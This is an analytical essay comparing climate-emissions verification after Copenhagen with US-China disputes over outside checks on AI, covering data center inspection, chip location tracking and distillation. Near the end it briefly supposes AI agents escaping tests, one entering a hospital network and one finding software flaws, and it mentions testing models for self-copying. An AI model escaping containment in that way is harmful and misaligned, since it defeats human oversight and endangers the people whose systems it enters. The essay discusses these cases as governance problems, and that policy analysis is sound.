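On the opening day, December 7, the United States asked for regular reporting and international review for all countries, according to *Copenhagen Highlights* (2009). The developing countries' negotiating group, which also spoke for China, rejected attempts to shift responsibility onto its members. The next day a newspaper published a leaked Danish draft that included international MRV of developing countries' actions. According to Lin and Buhi's *The Copenhagen Accord and the Silent Incorporation of the Polluter Pays Principle* (2010), which reconstructs the conference from official statements and news reports, the Chinese negotiator Su Wei objected to this more strongly than to the draft's proposed peak year for those countries' emissions. On December 16 China, India, Brazil and South Africa offered large cuts but insisted that they be voluntary and not subject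 to outside verification.

On December 17 US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton backed a plan for rich countries to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for poorer ones. She made it conditional on transparency from the big developing economies, and called a refusal even to pursue transparency "a kind of deal breaker." China had little of this money to lose, since the chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, had already said he did not expect US public funds to go there. The pressure came through the countries that hoped for the money. Lee's *How China Stiffed the World in Copenhagen*, a hostile commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, called the offer a clever trap because those countries would blame China if the fund fell through.

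China had begun to shift its position by then. He Yafei, a vice foreign minister, said that day that China would consider voluntary "international exchanges" of information. The next day Premier Wen Jiabao promised better monitoring at home, more openness and international dialogue, but not external verification. President Barack Obama told the conference that without accountability any agreement would be "empty words on a page."

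The two sides disagree about why Wen missed a meeting of leaders on the night of December 17 and sent officials to later ones. Western newspapers described a snub, and some said he was angry about the demand for verification. The Chinese government said nobody had formally invited him to the night meeting. The Chinese journalist Cao adds in *When China said “no”* that India's climate envoy publicly raised the missing invitation on December 18. This makes the Chinese account of that night more credible, but it does not explain the later absences.

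By then the dispute had narrowed to one sentence. A draft from that day, in Scientific American's *Draft text of new "Copenhagen Accord"* (2009), already provided for developing countries to report every two years and accept international checks on foreign-funded actions. The paragraph on their reports had a bracketed space for wording from the United States and China. Obama and Wen had met for 55 minutes around midday. Late that evening Obama and Clinton walked into a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders, and the five countries reached a deal.

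The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) replaced the bracketed text with a promise of "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that would "ensure that national sovereignty is respected." The checks depended on who was taking the action and who paid for it.

| What countries promised | Who would check it |
|---|---|
| Rich countries' targets and finance | International MRV under UN guidelines |
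| Developing countries' actions with foreign support | International MRV |
| Developing countries' actions without foreign support | The country itself, which reports every two years and takes part in international consultations and analysis |

Wen had kept China in charge of verifying the actions it funded itself, while Obama had obtained some foreign scrutiny of them. In *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord*, Bodansky (2010) considered this scrutiny modest but a real change, since the large developing countries had never before opened self-funded actions to any international process. Lee thought Obama had backed down. Neither could yet know who was right, because the guidelines did not exist. Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua stopped the full conference from adopting the accord, which they said a small group had negotiated in secret, so the conference only took note of it.

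### Equity, growth and bad statistics

China's public argument was mainly about fairness. Wen said that developed countries had produced 80 percent of emissions over the past 200 years and had an "unshirkable moral responsibility" to cut their emissions deeply and to pay. The negotiator Yu Qingtai said it was unfair to ask China and India to carry the same responsibility as rich countries. China's economic output per person was then about $6,000, against $47,500 in the United States, and nearly a quarter of its carbon dioxide emissions in 2004 came from making goods for export. Harris answers that China was already the largest emitter and that its emissions per person had passed the world average by 2008.

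These are good arguments about who should cut emissions and by how much, but they don't explain why outsiders should not ask whether a reported figure is right. A poor country can have a smaller duty to cut emissions than a rich one and still report its emissions accurately.

The complaint about unmet promises is more relevant, because it concerns who gets checked. By the OECD's count, rich countries first reached the promised $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late. Oxfam, which counts loans at much less than face value and excludes money only loosely connected to climate, put the real value that year at $28 billion to $35 billion. Donors resist stricter accounting of their aid much as China resisted stricter accounting of its emissions. Governments were still arguing over climate finance at the UN conference in November 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026*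 (2026).

American and British officials gave a different account. Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, accused China of trying to "hijack" the conference. Clinton argued that a deal needed transparency so that each country could believe the others were acting. Many senators agreed, and the administration needed their votes for a climate law. Experts already reviewed the United States' own emissions inventory, so it was asking China to accept a kind of scrutiny it accepted itself. But the American offer was weak, about 4 percent below 1990 levels by 2020 by Cao's estimate, and it was not legally binding either. Cao argues that Washington was content with a weak accord because Congress was not ready for a strong one. The climate bill failed in the Senate the following summer.

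Fear for economic growth probably explains much of the Chinese position. Cao quotes the Chinese delegate Lü Xuedu on a proposal to halve world emissions by 2050, which would have left 10.5 billion tonnes a year for the whole world. China alone had emitted 6 billion in 2005. Beijing was wary of any language that might lead to a cap. Given that worry, a voluntary target that foreigners check every two years could look like a commitment, which would be a reason to refuse the checks even if the figures were honest. This is an inference from China's wider position, and no Chinese official quoted in these accounts gives this reason.

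Harris adds two motives that Chinese officials had less reason to publicize. The central government could not guarantee that local officials would carry out its pledges, and it had little capacity to monitor emissions. Lee argues that Wen feared foreign experts would discover how badly local officials falsified their numbers. He offers no evidence of what Wen thought, and he imagines teams of inspectors traveling around the country, which would have been much more intrusive than the reviews that rich countries underwent. But he was right that the local figures were poor. In 2012 Dabo Guan and colleagues compared China's two official sets of energy data for 2010, one national and one added up from the provinces. The emissions calculated from them differed by 1.4 billion tonnes, about as much as Japan emitted in a year.

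Bradley, of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, defended the national figures before a US congressional commission in 2010. He said statisticians in Beijing could compare independent reports, so they would notice if a power company claimed to burn more coal than the mines had produced. They had noticed a strange dip in coal output in the early 2000s and publicly corrected it. Bradley thought the totals were already good enough to show whether China was making progress on its target. The national office may have been right to distrust the provinces, so the mismatch that Guan's team found does not refute him, but it shows how much the national total depended on which numbers Beijing chose.

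A month before the conference, Smith (2009), in *International Climate Change Policy*, told the US Senate that countries could monitor one another's emissions through an international body, with a procedure for settling disputes like the World Trade Organization's. This would have answered the complaint that only some countries faced judgment. But it would also have let outsiders rule against a government, which neither Beijing nor the Senate was likely to accept.

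### From Cancún to Paris

A year later in Cancún, nearly all governments adopted the accord's main elements as a formal decision. Bodansky had been too pessimistic in suspecting that climate diplomacy would not get beyond the accord for some time. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, had proposed ways to make consultations and analysis acceptable to both sides. The Cancún decision required the process to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty." Technical experts would analyze each report in consultation with the government that wrote it, and other governments could then ask questions in an open session. Nobody was to discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate.

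Governments settled the details in Durban in 2011 and asked developing countries for a first report by the end of 2014. China sent its first in January 2017.

By then the Paris Agreement of 2015 had replaced the separate procedures for rich and developing countries with a single one. Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping had helped prepare for this that September with a joint statement supporting a stronger transparency system, with flexibility for countries with less capacity. Article 13 of the agreement requires every country to report its emissions and progress and to undergo expert review. It repeats the Cancún formula almost word for word, so the limits that China had won for developing countries now protected the United States as well.

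Both sides made concessions. China accepted technical review of actions it funded itself, which it had refused in 2009, and the United States accepted that the review could not compel anyone. The United States gave up little, since its negotiators also wanted to avoid terms that would need the Senate's approval.

### One review, from report to findings

Every two years a government submits a transparency report with its emissions inventory and an account of progress toward its target. The first reports were due by the end of 2024. Developing countries that need flexibility may cover fewer gases or fewer years, but they must say where they do this and how they plan to improve.

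The UN climate secretariat then appoints a review team from a list of experts nominated by governments. No member may come from the country under review. The team reads the report and sends questions some weeks before a formal review week. For a country's first report, the experts normally travel to the capital to meet the officials who compiled it, though a developing country may choose a remote review instead.

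One of their standard checks is to calculate emissions twice. Suppose a country mines 900 million tonnes of coal, imports 150 million, exports 10 million and adds 20 million to its stockpiles:

900 + 150 − 10 − 20 = 1,020 million tonnes available to burn

If power plants, factories and homes together report burning 950 million tonnes of coal, 70 million tonnes are missing, or about 7 percent. The reviewers would ask for an explanation. Factories may have turned some of the coal into chemicals instead of burning it, or the survey may have missed small brickworks. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of bookkeeping to look for missing uranium, but they also visit the storeroom and weigh the stock, which the climate experts do not do. If the mines and the factories both left out the same 70 million tonnes, the totals would match and the experts would probably not notice.

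A government can mark data as confidential. If a country has only one cement producer, for example, the government may merge cement with another category so that competitors cannot work out the company's output. The reviewers can ask to see the separate figures but must keep them secret.

The team sends the government a draft, considers its comments and publishes a final report. The team can recommend corrections where the country has not met a reporting requirement. It is not allowed to judge whether the target is ambitious enough, whether domestic policies are adequate, or whether a developing country needed the flexibility it claimed. Other governments can then question the country in a public session.

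A country faces no penalty for a bad review. If it fails to submit a required report, a separate committee takes up the case and can publish a finding that the country failed to report. The committee cannot impose fines or suspend a country's rights. If a government ignores a recommendation, reviewers will probably repeat it two years later.

### China's reports before and after

China now reports much more often than before Copenhagen, and its figures are less out of date when they appear.

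| China submitted a report in | Inventory years covered | Age of the newest data |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1994 | 10 years |
| 2012 | 2005 | 7 years |
| January 2017 | 2012 | About 4 years |
| 2019 | 2010 and 2014 | 5 years |
| December 2023 | 2017 and 2018 | 5 years |
| December 2024 | 2020 and 2021 | 3 years |

The last entry is China's first biennial transparency report under the Paris rules. The improvement fits the claim that soft review works, but China also needed better data for itself. Bradley observed in 2010 that it was building its reporting systems largely to design and carry out its own policies, and foreign agencies, including the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), were helping. The deadlines probably explain the timing of some reports, since the 2024 one arrived on schedule, but the government missed the earlier deadline of 2014.

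The largest known correction to China's figures came from a national economic census, not from international review. The census found coal use by small companies and factories that earlier surveys had missed. Official statistics published in 2015 showed that the country had been burning up to 17 percent more coal a year than it had disclosed. For 2012 the difference was about 600 million tonnes. Early estimates put the extra carbon dioxide at almost a billion tonnes a year, more than Germany emitted. China had not yet submitted its first report under the Cancún process, so foreign experts had had no occasion to ask about the gap.

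The correction supports parts of both Lee's and Bradley's arguments. The old totals were badly wrong, as Lee suspected, and Bradley had been too confident in the cross-checks. But Chinese statisticians found the error and published it shortly before the Paris conference, when it was embarrassing. A government that saw its coal figures mainly as propaganda would have had good reason to wait a few months. The revision went back many years, so it also raised the 2005 baseline, which softened its effect on the intensity target. China later announced that it had cut its intensity by 48.4 percent by 2020, more than it had promised.

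Foreign estimates had also been wrong, in the other direction. Also in 2015, Zhu Liu and colleagues tested coal from Chinese mines and found that its emission factors averaged 40 percent below the international default values. They put China's 2013 emissions 14 percent below the leading foreign databases, even after allowing for higher coal consumption. Other specialists disputed the size of this correction, but it was still a reason not to treat a gap between an official figure and an outside estimate as proof of cheating.

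Domestic checks have become stricter since then, partly because money depends on them. China requires large emitters to hold tradable permits. The market covers about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 65 percent of the national total, according to *China’s cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. A power company that can show its coal contains less carbon needs fewer permits, so it has a reason to doctor the samples. In 2022 the environment ministry publicly named four consulting firms for falsifying such data, which showed that Beijing was willing to expose some of the cheating. Foreign reviewers working from national totals would have had little chance of catching it.

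The official figures remain hard to check in other ways. *China steps up efforts to combat climate change* (People's Daily Online, 2026) cites the government's own annual report for a 17.7 percent fall in carbon intensity between 2020 and 2025, against a target of 18 percent. Anyone testing this figure must know how the government counted economic output, which emissions it included and whether it used the same method in both years. Expert reviewers can ask about all three. They could examine China's 2024 report on the same terms, including its methods and omissions, but they had no mandate to say whether its targets were too weak.

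### The United States leaves

The United States submitted its first transparency report in December 2024, in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement for a second time. That April the government missed the deadline for its annual emissions inventory under the 1992 convention. The EPA had already compiled the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it. In September the EPA proposed to end most of the program under which thousands of large American facilities report their emissions.

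The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on January 27, 2026. That month Trump also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 convention, which a country can do one year after giving formal notice. The United States had made international scrutiny a condition of the Copenhagen deal and was now abandoning that scrutiny, while China continued to report.

The Trump administration rejected the climate agreements as a whole, as unfair and costly to the United States. It had not objected that the reviews were intrusive, so softer rules would not have kept the country in. Stricter rules would not have done so either, since any country may withdraw. But the withdrawal weakens the old American argument that China's reluctance to accept review made it the unreliable partner.

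### Measuring emissions without permission

Satellites and weather stations can measure a country's emissions without its permission, so they could in principle do for climate agreements what national technical means did for missile treaties. They work well for some gases, such as CFC-11, which was once common in refrigerators and foam. It destroys ozone and warms the planet, and a worldwide ban on making it took full effect in 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again. Measurements in South Korea and Japan then traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, which was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, plus or minus 3,000. Chinese authorities stepped up factory inspections, and the emissions soon fell.

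CFC-11 was an easy case because it has no natural source and nearly all new production was illegal, so even with an error of more than 40 percent, there was no doubt that something was wrong.

Methane is harder to trace because it comes from wetlands and cattle as well as gas wells. Independent measurements have still exposed large errors in reported emissions. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues combined ground and aircraft measurements and estimated that the US oil and gas industry leaked about 60 percent more methane than the EPA recorded in its inventory, which expert reviewers had been reading every year. The EPA had calculated leaks largely from equipment counts and standard factors, which missed the few sites with serious malfunctions.

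Carbon dioxide is the most important greenhouse gas and the hardest to check at national level. Plants and soils take up and release more than ten times as much of it each year as people emit from fossil fuels. Even a large power plant may raise the concentration in the air above it by less than one percent. In 2017 Ray Nassar and colleagues used NASA's OCO-2 satellite to estimate the daily emissions of individual American power plants, and came within 1 to 17 percent of the reported figures. The satellite had to pass close to a plant in clear weather, which happens only a few times a year at most places. Adding up these daily estimates does not give a reliable total for a country with thousands of plants, cars, boilers and cement kilns.

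Most independent estimates of a country's carbon dioxide emissions therefore start with its own energy statistics. Researchers can improve the estimates with trade records from other countries, tests of coal or satellite images of steam rising from cooling towers. But if three databases agree on a Chinese total because they all use the Chinese government's coal figure, their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right.

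Zhu Liu's team gave its estimate for 2013 a margin of 7.3 percent either way. If a hypothetical country reported 10 billion tonnes and a careful independent estimate with the same margin came to 10.7 billion, the range would run from about 9.9 to 11.5 billion. The official figure would lie inside it, so the estimate could not prove underreporting even if the government had hidden 700 million tonnes. A discrepancy of 20 percent would put the official figure outside the range. Changes from one year to the next are somewhat easier to track than the level of emissions, because an error in a coal emission factor affects both years alike.

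China's newest target makes this margin more important. In September 2025 Xi promised that by 2035 the country would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak, without saying how high the peak would be. The promised cut is about as large as the error in a good independent estimate of China's carbon dioxide emissions alone, and forests and other gases add more uncertainty. Outsiders could probably tell if emissions were still growing strongly, but they would need Beijing's own figures, and honest answers to questions about them, to know whether China had cut emissions by 7 percent or by 3.

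## 2023 to 2026: what governments say about outside checks on AI

No government has publicly agreed to let foreign inspectors into its data centers to check what it does with AI. The United States rejects international control of AI outright. China supports international cooperation on AI safety, but its main proposals put national sovereignty first and give foreign inspectors no access. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, a much smaller commitment than inspection.

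American export controls come closest to foreign inspection of data centers. In 2024 the US Commerce Department created a general authorization for foreign data centers that wanted to import advanced AI chips, and applicants had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Companies accept these visits to get the chips, but the arrangement doesn't let other countries inspect American data centers. European Union law also lets regulators examine models sold in Europe, but this is oversight of companies rather than of other states.

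### Two kinds of refusal

The United States became more opposed to outside checks on AI over these years. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, which gave AI developers a strong responsibility to test their systems but set up no way to check that they did. Days earlier, President Joe Biden had ordered American companies to report to the federal government any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

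In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. A year later, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Two days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice.

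The US government says it opposes outside checks because regulation would slow innovation and no outside body should have authority over American technology. Neither reason concerns what an inspector might see. The government probably also objects because American companies have the strongest models, so any limit on the most advanced AI would bind them first. Trump does not object to checking other countries, since in 2025 he offered to lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

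China's refusal is less direct. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing AI systems according to their risk and supports discussion of an international institution under the United Nations. It also says AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. An action plan of July 2025 again lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

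These documents leave each government to test its own companies' systems, much as China wanted to verify its own climate actions in 2009. They also reflect a complaint about American export controls on chips. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan, a founding member of the new organization, warned against using safety measures to deny technology to others. Washington does restrict what China can buy, but that is a poor reason to refuse a check that would apply equally to both countries.

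China has at least once let American inspectors examine Chinese records despite its concern for sovereignty. For more than a decade, Beijing stopped American regulators from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the auditors' papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 the United States passed a law under which those companies could be expelled from American stock exchanges. Beijing agreed in August 2022 to inspections in Hong Kong, where more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks that autumn. They chose which audits to examine and saw the complete papers, although some personal data was view-only. Beijing gave way under the threat of expulsion, but governments that keep inspectors out of their data centers face no comparable threat now, and audit papers hold far fewer military secrets than data centers do.

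### The talks of 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on the risks of AI in May 2024, in Geneva. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to verify this.

Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicted that suspicion over intent, access and verification could easily disrupt them. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that former American officials favored the talks because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to talk, but it also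 gives Beijing a reason to disclose little. Khrushchev objected on the same grounds in 1961 to monitoring before any disarmament.

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) found experts hopeful that the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite their mistrust of each other.

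Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry was more reserved when asked about the new name, saying that the leaders had discussed AI in depth and that it respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

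Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for notification or what each side would tell the other. Even with clear rules, each government would rely on the other to report its own incidents. If a Chinese AI agent broke out of a test and entered a hospital's network, Beijing would decide whether that counted as an incident and how much to disclose. Washington could ask questions through the channel but could not send anyone to inspect.

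The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the agreement more modestly. The Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), says Xi called for more communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention guardrails.

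EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the regional summit in the same city that day. The two positions are compatible, since a bargain between two presidents gives no international body any authority. The guardrails had no published text, so an inspector had nothing to check yet.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders made one specific promise, to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account leaves this out. The promise would also be among the hardest to verify. A targeting system looks the same from outside whether an officer studies each target for ten minutes or approves a list of fifty in ten seconds. An inspector would need the system's records and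 a way to confirm they were complete, and few armed forces would give such records to a rival.

### What an inspector might see in a data center

Neither government has publicly proposed visits to the other's data centers, so their fears about such visits have to be inferred mainly from what the buildings contain. The same risks would worry them to different degrees.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies rent computing power from commercial companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The most secret American work runs in separate facilities, but less secret government work can share buildings, networks and staff with ordinary customers. A list of the jobs running on a cluster might show an inspector which agencies used it and when they were busiest. Covering computer screens would not protect that information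 if the inspector needed the list itself as evidence. The CIA and the National Security Agency raised similar objections in 1987 to Soviet visits near their equipment.

A visit would also expose how much computing power a country has. Anyone who knows the number of chips can estimate the largest model their owner could train:

Calculations available = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time in useful work × duration

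A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 90 days if the chips did useful work 40 percent of the time. That is three times the level at which Biden's order required a report. Enforcing a cap on training runs would require this figure, and a rival planning its own program would want it too. A weak country might refuse inspection to hide its weakness, as Khrushchev probably did with his missiles. Satellite pictures of cooling equipment and power lines already give a rough idea of the largest sites, so inspection would reveal the most about small or disguised ones.

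An honest host can show that a declared data center follows the rules, but this does not show that it has no undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement. A suspicious government would therefore keep asking to inspect more sites, and each visit would reveal a little more about the host.

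The worry that inspections would expose supply routes is mainly China's. Investigators could use the serial numbers on chips in a Chinese data center to trace the distributor that sold them and the middlemen who moved them. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American inspectors counting chips for an AI agreement would be collecting evidence for export prosecutions, however strictly the agreement limited their task. They could count the chips without reading the serial numbers, but it would then be harder to tell whether the host had moved the same chips from one site to the next.

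Theft of model weights is a greater danger for American companies than for the several leading Chinese companies that publish the weights of their strongest models for anyone to download. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. An escorted visitor is unlikely to copy it, because companies encrypt the files and watch the exits, but could notice how the guards and networks operate and tell hackers.

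If the two governments allowed each other equal visits, they would therefore reveal different secrets, and each could honestly believe that it was giving up more. Official accounts of the 2026 summits describe the relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity," which makes it harder for either government to offer openly unequal terms.

### Distillation

On September 8, 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale." The Next Web reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six. The method is called distillation. A company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without ever seeing the strong model's weights or training code.

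The American company Anthropic had described such campaigns in February. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to build a competing model.

At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. They were right that it is common. American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But this defense does not address the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of service, and it is not an admission that the six companies did what the agencies alleged.

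The two governments also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Washington has an interest in the larger estimate because that estimate strengthens the case for stricter controls, while Chinese companies benefit from the smaller one.

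In the dispute over distillation, American agencies now treat even the answers of a publicly sold product as something to protect from China, so they would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near the machines that produce them. Beijing sees restrictions on chips and models as attempts to hold China back, and it could see American inspections the same way. But keeping inspectors out would not stop distillation, which needs only an internet connection and an account. If Washington wanted proof that Chinese companies had stopped, it would have to ask to see their training data, which is one of the most intrusive requests anyone could make of an AI company.

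### Tracking chips

The United States and China are already arguing over a mild form of outside check, verifying where exported AI chips are. American law restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but buyers in other countries sometimes ship them there. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended exploring the same idea.

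One method uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = 300 kilometers × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be nearby in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after four milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometers. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delay. The method would fail if a smuggler could extract the chip's secret key and reply from a computer near the server. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply.

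This check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would still pass. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, therefore treat location, user and use as separate things to verify. They think the methods could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

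China objected before any such rule existed. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker model made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was ready. It published no evidence that the H20 had tracking or remote shutdown features.

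Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building secret controls or "kill switches" into hardware, saying hackers would eventually find and use them. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s so that it could listen to encrypted calls. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip.

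Reber's argument is strong against a hidden switch that can disable a chip, but weaker against a location check, which can run as ordinary software with the owner's knowledge and cannot turn anything off. Nvidia seems to have accepted this difference, because in December 2025 it confirmed it was developing optional software that could show customers where their chips were. The company also had a commercial reason to object, since suspicion of its chips would reduce its sales in China.

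Chinese suspicion also had some basis. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Location data from chips inside China could also help Washington map the country's data centers. But the regulator may also have questioned Nvidia because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Public evidence does not show whether security or industrial policy mattered more.

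Location checks appear not to have become a general legal duty by September 2026. Avellar and Grunewald were still setting out steps by which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, could introduce them within about a year. Under a 2004 understanding, American officials can already visit Chinese companies to check on controlled goods, with the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation.

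Those visits often stalled. In October 2022 the bureau announced that if a foreign government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, the company would go on a list that makes it harder for it to buy American goods. After another 60 days the company could face much stricter controls. Cooperation improved, and in August 2023 the bureau removed 27 Chinese companies from the list after confirming they were genuine. As with the auditors, Beijing allowed American visits when refusing them would hurt its own companies.

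Chips may be a harder case, because the main purpose of the American rules is to keep the best ones out of China. Washington tightened the rules again just before the Shenzhen summit, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new restrictions would test the détente. A tracking system first built to enforce those rules would be hard to present to Beijing as neutral arms control. The same system might be more acceptable if both countries' chips had it and neither government alone controlled the servers.

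### A joint paper on verification

Scholars from both countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24, 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). Its 12 authors include Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University.

The paper draws its precedents from past cooperation and proposes turning general goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "AI remains under human control" is too vague to inspect, but an outsider could confirm or refute that a company tested a particular model for the ability to copy itself before releasing it.

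Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches that could work together, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The names suggest that the first relies on checks by people and institutions, the second on technical evidence about a computation, and the third on controls on chips or data centers. They write that some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and that finding arrangements that both governments would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

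That caution is reasonable. An earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), concluded that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. But the methods it recommended developing for checking hardware require access for inspectors, which neither government has offered.

The paper is still evidence that the subject is open to discussion in China. In August another Chinese scholar, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, published *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Chinese academics seldom write at length on such matters against their government's wishes, but their articles do not commit the government to anything. In the United States the pressure comes from a company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council in September for small agreements first, such as a ban on using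 AI to make biological weapons, and then for systems that let governments verify one another's promises.

### Why a leader might refuse even to give warning

Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became too great, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as an assurance problem that reliable checks could solve. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained.

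Skeptics answer that assurance is only half of the problem, since a government that expects a decisive lead may not want a deal at all. In a simple model, a state accepts an agreement only if:

D > p × W × (1 − q)

For each government, D is the value of the agreement, W is the value of winning the race, p is its own estimate of its chance of winning, and q is the chance that the race ends in disaster for both sides. Losing and disaster both count as zero. Suppose winning is worth 10 and an equal agreement is worth 5 to each side. If both governments put their chance of winning at 60 percent and ignore the danger of disaster, each values the race at 6 and refuses the agreement. Their estimates add up to 120 percent, so they cannot both be right, but inspecting data centers would correct the mistake only if it changed their view of who was ahead.

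If both then come to believe the race carries a 20 percent risk of shared disaster, its value falls to 4.8 and they accept. A government that was 90 percent sure of winning would accept only if it put that risk above 44 percent. Inspection affects only D, which it can raise by reassuring each side that the other is keeping its word.

In theory, an agreement on unequal terms could satisfy a leader. But the rival would have to accept a smaller share and trust the leader not to demand more later, which is hard to reconcile with the language of fairness and reciprocity.

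Even sending an alert can put a government at a disadvantage. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and found an unknown flaw in software that Chinese ministries use. If Washington told Beijing, China could repair the flaw, which American intelligence might have wanted to exploit, and would also learn what the model could do. A government that expected to stay ahead would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

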